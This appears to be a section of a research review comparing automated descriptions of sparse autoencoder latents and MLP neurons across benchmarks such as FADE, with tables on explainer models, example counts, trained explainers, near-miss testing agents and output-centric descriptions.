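At layer 20, latents score about 0.10 lower than neurons on FADE's clarity test. If poor descriptions cause this gap, better ones should narrow it. However, a method that raises latents' scores could leave the gap unchanged if it helps neurons just as much. Most newer methods have published results only for latents. Those results can show that latent descriptions had room to improve, but not that latents have caught up with neurons.

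### Prompts, explainers and numbers of examples

Puri and colleagues changed one part of their pipeline at a time. Adding worked examples of the task to the explainer's prompt raised the latents' clarity from 0.53 with no examples to 0.60 with five and 0.61 with twenty. Responsiveness and purity also rose, by 0.05 and 0.03, but faithfulness showed no clear trend.

The choice of explainer also mattered. Clarity was 0.39 with Llama 3.2 1B, 0.54 with Llama 3.3 70B, 0.58 with GPT-4o mini and 0.61 with GPT-4o. The lowest figure exaggerates the effect, because the 1B model often failed to answer in a consistent format, and a 3B model reached 0.51. Kopf and colleagues report in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* that the smaller models they tried before settling on Gemini 1.5 Pro gave poor or generic descriptions.

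Scores differ even more between whole pipelines. Puri and colleagues' descriptions beat Neuronpedia's by 0.14 on clarity, which is larger than the gap between neurons and latents. A study that took its neuron descriptions from one pipeline and its latent descriptions from another could therefore make either type look better. Puri and colleagues refined their prompts with FADE's help, which probably explains part of their advantage.

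These experiments covered latents only. The number of example texts is one of the few things that Puri and colleagues varied for both types of unit:

| Example texts given to the explainer | Neurons' clarity | Latents' clarity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

Giving explainers ten times as many examples improved descriptions of neurons at least as much as descriptions of latents, so the gap didn't close. If explainers left out the conditions for a latent's activation only because they saw too few texts, the latent descriptions should have improved more. Showing activations as numbers instead of marking the active tokens did narrow the gap slightly, raising the score for latents from 0.57 to 0.59 while the score for neurons stayed at 0.67.

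Nobody has combined twenty worked examples, 50 texts and numerical activations. If their gains simply added up, latents would reach about 0.66. But neurons already reach 0.69 with 50 texts, and worked examples might help them too.

### Mixing strong and random examples

The choice of examples may matter more than their number. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, used latents to study how a model divides work among its specialised parts. For each latent, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the five texts with the strongest activations and five drawn at random from the rest. They had found that the strongest texts are often nearly alike, which leads the explainer to name a surface pattern they share. They included the random texts to bring out the latent's more general role.

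They don't compare scores with and without the random texts. The reasoning suggests the mix should help most with descriptions that are too narrow, such as "lighthouses" for a latent that also responds to other towers. It could worsen descriptions that are already too broad, the main fault Puri and colleagues found. The prompt also includes a preference for phrases of two to six words, which leaves little room for a condition such as "only after a negative verb".

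*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar mix, with up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. It also scores descriptions on near misses, which are texts that activate a latent with a similar direction but not the latent being described. The explainer doesn't receive these texts when it writes the description.

### Training an explainer on activations

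He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a model to write descriptions that activate the latent. Their explainer doesn't read example texts. It is a copy of the model under study, tuned to follow instructions, and it receives the latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{v}$ directly. A fixed prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the second layer the researchers change that token's vector $\mathbf{h}$ to

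$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\frac{\|\mathbf{h}\|}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}\,\mathbf{v}$$

The scaling makes the added direction the same length as the vector it is added to. The explainer first learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then writes several candidate descriptions for each of a new set of latents, and another model writes texts from each candidate. A candidate's score is the latent's strongest activation on any of its texts. Training makes the explainer more likely to write the highest-scoring candidate and less likely to write a plausible one that scored clearly lower. The improved explainer then writes new candidates for a second round.

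The main test is generative accuracy, which measures how reliably texts written from a description activate the latent. The table gives each model's average across two layers, in percent.

| Descriptions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini | 24 | 31 | 27 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 44 | 51 | 27 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 53 | 32 |
| SAEExplainer | 50 | 55 | 40 |

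In the two smaller models, using a stronger explainer accounts for most of the improvement over Neuronpedia's default descriptions, and the special training adds a little more. Many of the default descriptions could therefore have been better. One latent looked unresponsive because its description was too broad. The description was originally "references to naval ships and their specifications", and no text written from it activated the latent. After two rounds of training, the description mentioned the commissioning, cancellation and fate of Royal Navy ships, and every text written from it activated the latent.

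Even the best descriptions fail about half the time. Some of those failures may come from the latents themselves, but Tian and colleagues got much higher success rates when they measured sensitivity by giving the writer examples instead of descriptions. The comparison is rough because their latents came from other SAEs and had passed a filter, but it suggests that descriptions can still improve.

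The training could also make descriptions too narrow. A candidate description needs only one strongly activating text to score well, so naming a single reliable trigger is enough. SAEExplainer's description of one latent in Gemma 2 9B mentions the Dart programming language, one of its libraries and a particular file. A text packed with those terms activated the latent more strongly than any example in Neuronpedia's records, but that doesn't show how many of the latent's ordinary activations involve Dart. The main comparison by He and colleagues can't settle whether the descriptions are too narrow, because it relies on newly written texts and interventions, which hardly penalise narrow descriptions.

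The experiments didn't include neurons. The same approach could work for them, since a neuron also writes a direction into the residual stream, and training might raise neurons' scores just as much.

### Agents that test near misses

An explainer that sees only activating texts has to guess which similar texts would not activate the latent. An AI agent can test its guess by writing a text that nearly fits the description and running it through the model. Han, Xu and colleagues built such an agent in *SAGE* (2025). It starts with four possible descriptions based on the ten texts that activate the latent most strongly. It then writes test texts, measures the latent's activation on them, and accepts, rejects or revises each description.

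GPT-5 did all the agent's work and also wrote the single-attempt descriptions used for comparison, so a stronger explainer can't account for the gain. The test covered 120 units, ten from each of four layers in three models. Two models had SAE latents and one had transcoder latents. Averaged over all layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well a description predicts activations on existing text, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

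One would expect this if the original descriptions were too broad, a fault that recognition tests largely fail to detect. One description covered English negative contractions in general, but the latent did not activate on "won't" or "don't", so the agent narrowed the description to "can't". Another latent activates on locks in computer code, which stop two processes from using the same data at once. The agent found that it does not activate on "He turned the lock on the door".

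The agent revises its descriptions using much the same kind of test later used to score them, so the gain in generative accuracy probably looks larger than it would on a different test. The results for individual layers are also noisy because they are based on only ten units each.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use near misses more systematically. For every candidate description, their agent writes 12 texts that should activate the unit and 12 closely matched texts that should not. In one case, the initial description mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology, but the agent found that the latent responds to informal French. A revised description ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

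These percentages are less impressive than they seem, because each initial description was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The individual cases are better evidence that testing can correct a description. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also applied the agent to neurons, but only in models trained to have mostly zero weights, and they didn't compare those neurons with latents.

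### An audit of 50 descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand how often standard descriptions fail. They examined the first 50 latents of a 16K Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b, the same width and layer as in FADE's main comparison. The descriptions came from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard pipeline. Nineteen of the 50 failed at least one of the researchers' criteria:

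| Fault | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Missed that the latent is better explained by its effect on the output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

The seven descriptions of the wrong breadth make up 14% of the sample, close to the 15% of latents that would have to score zero on clarity to account for FADE's entire gap at this layer. The match may be a coincidence, since the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 26% and the category includes narrow descriptions, which clarity hardly penalises. The audit also included no neurons, so it can't show that latents fail more often than neurons.

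Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these faults, using Claude Haiku 4.5. It could test near misses, sample weaker activations and change the latent's activation while the model generated text. On 27 latents, its descriptions averaged 81.6% on recognition scores, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%. Descriptions by human experts, who had similar tools, averaged 67.6%.

They regard this as weak evidence that the latents themselves set a ceiling, since some may have no clean one-sentence description. But the scoring may also fail to reward more accurate descriptions. For one latent, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' description also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. A scorer model can easily apply the shorter description but tends to misapply the qualifications in the longer one. The agent could see its own scores as it worked,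 and its descriptions gradually became closer to Delphi's in style.

Testing near misses may still be useful, despite the contrast with SAGE. SAGE made its largest gains on texts written from the descriptions, and Parkhamchuk and Payne didn't use a generation score, which tests such texts. Running one on their 27 latents would show whether the experts' descriptions were better than Delphi's in a way that detection misses.

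### Describing what a unit promotes

Seven of the audited descriptions failed because the latent's role lies mainly in the model's next word. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two ways to describe that role. One multiplies the unit's output direction $\mathbf{v}$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token:

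$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v})$$

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling before this step. The unit most strongly promotes the 50 tokens with the highest scores in $\mathbf{w}$ and suppresses the 50 with the lowest. The explainer writes a description from these two lists without seeing any activating text. The other method raises the unit's activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

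*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the work, shows why it can matter to describe both the words that activate a latent and the words it promotes. One latent in Gemma-2-2b activates on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", but promotes "week", "day" and "year". It seems to help complete phrases such as "election year", which neither list alone would reveal.

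The paper tests descriptions of both neurons and latents. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated ones. The description passes if the unit's strongest activation in each sentence is higher, on average, for the first five. In the output test, a judge sees three sets of texts, one generated while the researchers amplified the unit and two for random units, and has to pick the set that fits the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed.

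| Units | Input: activating texts | Input: promoted tokens | Input: all methods | Output: activating texts | Output: promoted tokens | Output: all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b latents, residual stream | 57 | 50 | 67 | 49 | 57 | 65 |
| Gemma-2-2b latents, MLP output | 50 | 21 | 56 | 35 | 37 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B latents, residual stream | 30 | 18 | 36 | 72 | 64 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 86 | 71 | 86 | 37 | 46 | 42 |

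The "all methods" columns show results for descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote from the activating texts and both output lists. These descriptions improved the Gemma latents' scores on both tests but had little effect on the neurons' scores on the input test.

FADE's results also show the trade-off between describing a latent's inputs and describing its outputs. When Puri and colleagues described latents from the unembedding matrix alone, faithfulness was 0.29, up from 0.21 with their usual method, but clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because the tokens a latent promotes don't reveal what activates it.

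The output scores also suggest that location matters more than the type of unit. Descriptions based on activating texts did barely better than guessing for both neurons and latents in the MLP, but much better for latents in the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, which could make their units harder to use for steering. FADE compared MLP neurons with residual-stream latents, so its large faithfulness gap may come partly from location.

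### How far the input gap narrows

Neurons score much higher than latents on the input test, even latents from a version of the same Llama model. The same model writes both the unrelated sentences and the others, so differences between machine-written and ordinary text can't explain the gap. But the pass mark favors neurons. A useless description of a neuron passes about half the time, because one of the two average activations has to be higher. A useless description of a latent usually fails, because the latent doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences.

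A simple way to correct for chance is to assume that each description either works or has a 50% chance of passing anyway. If a share $k$ works, the pass rate is $k+\tfrac12(1-k)$. A pass rate of 0.86 then means about 71% of the neuron descriptions work, compared with 57% for Gemma's residual-stream latents and 30% for Llama's. With the combined method, the shares are about 72%, 67% and 36%, respectively.

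The neurons' lead over the Gemma latents falls from about 14 points to 6, which supports the view that descriptions cause part of the gap. But those neurons and latents come from different models, and the lead over the Llama latents shrinks only from about 41 points to 36. The combined method also uses more evidence and may produce longer descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that a longer description makes it more likely that a sentence contains at least one activating token.

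Neuron descriptions can improve too. Transluce's descriptions of the Llama neurons passed the input test 90% of the time, four percentage points more than ordinary descriptions. In FADE, Transluce's descriptions had slightly higher clarity than Puri and colleagues' descriptions of neurons in the same model, but much lower responsiveness and purity. So selecting descriptions by simulation, as Transluce did, didn't improve every other score.

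The search found no 2026 method with results for both MLP neurons and SAE latents in the same model. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which turns latents' internal directions into descriptions, is designed for latents. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) is too, and it revises linked hypotheses about what activates a latent, what the latent promotes and how the two are connected. Arora and colleagues argue that new methods for learning latents should include a comparison with MLP neurons. New description methods need the same comparison, because stronger explainers and near-miss tests may also improve descriptions of neurons.
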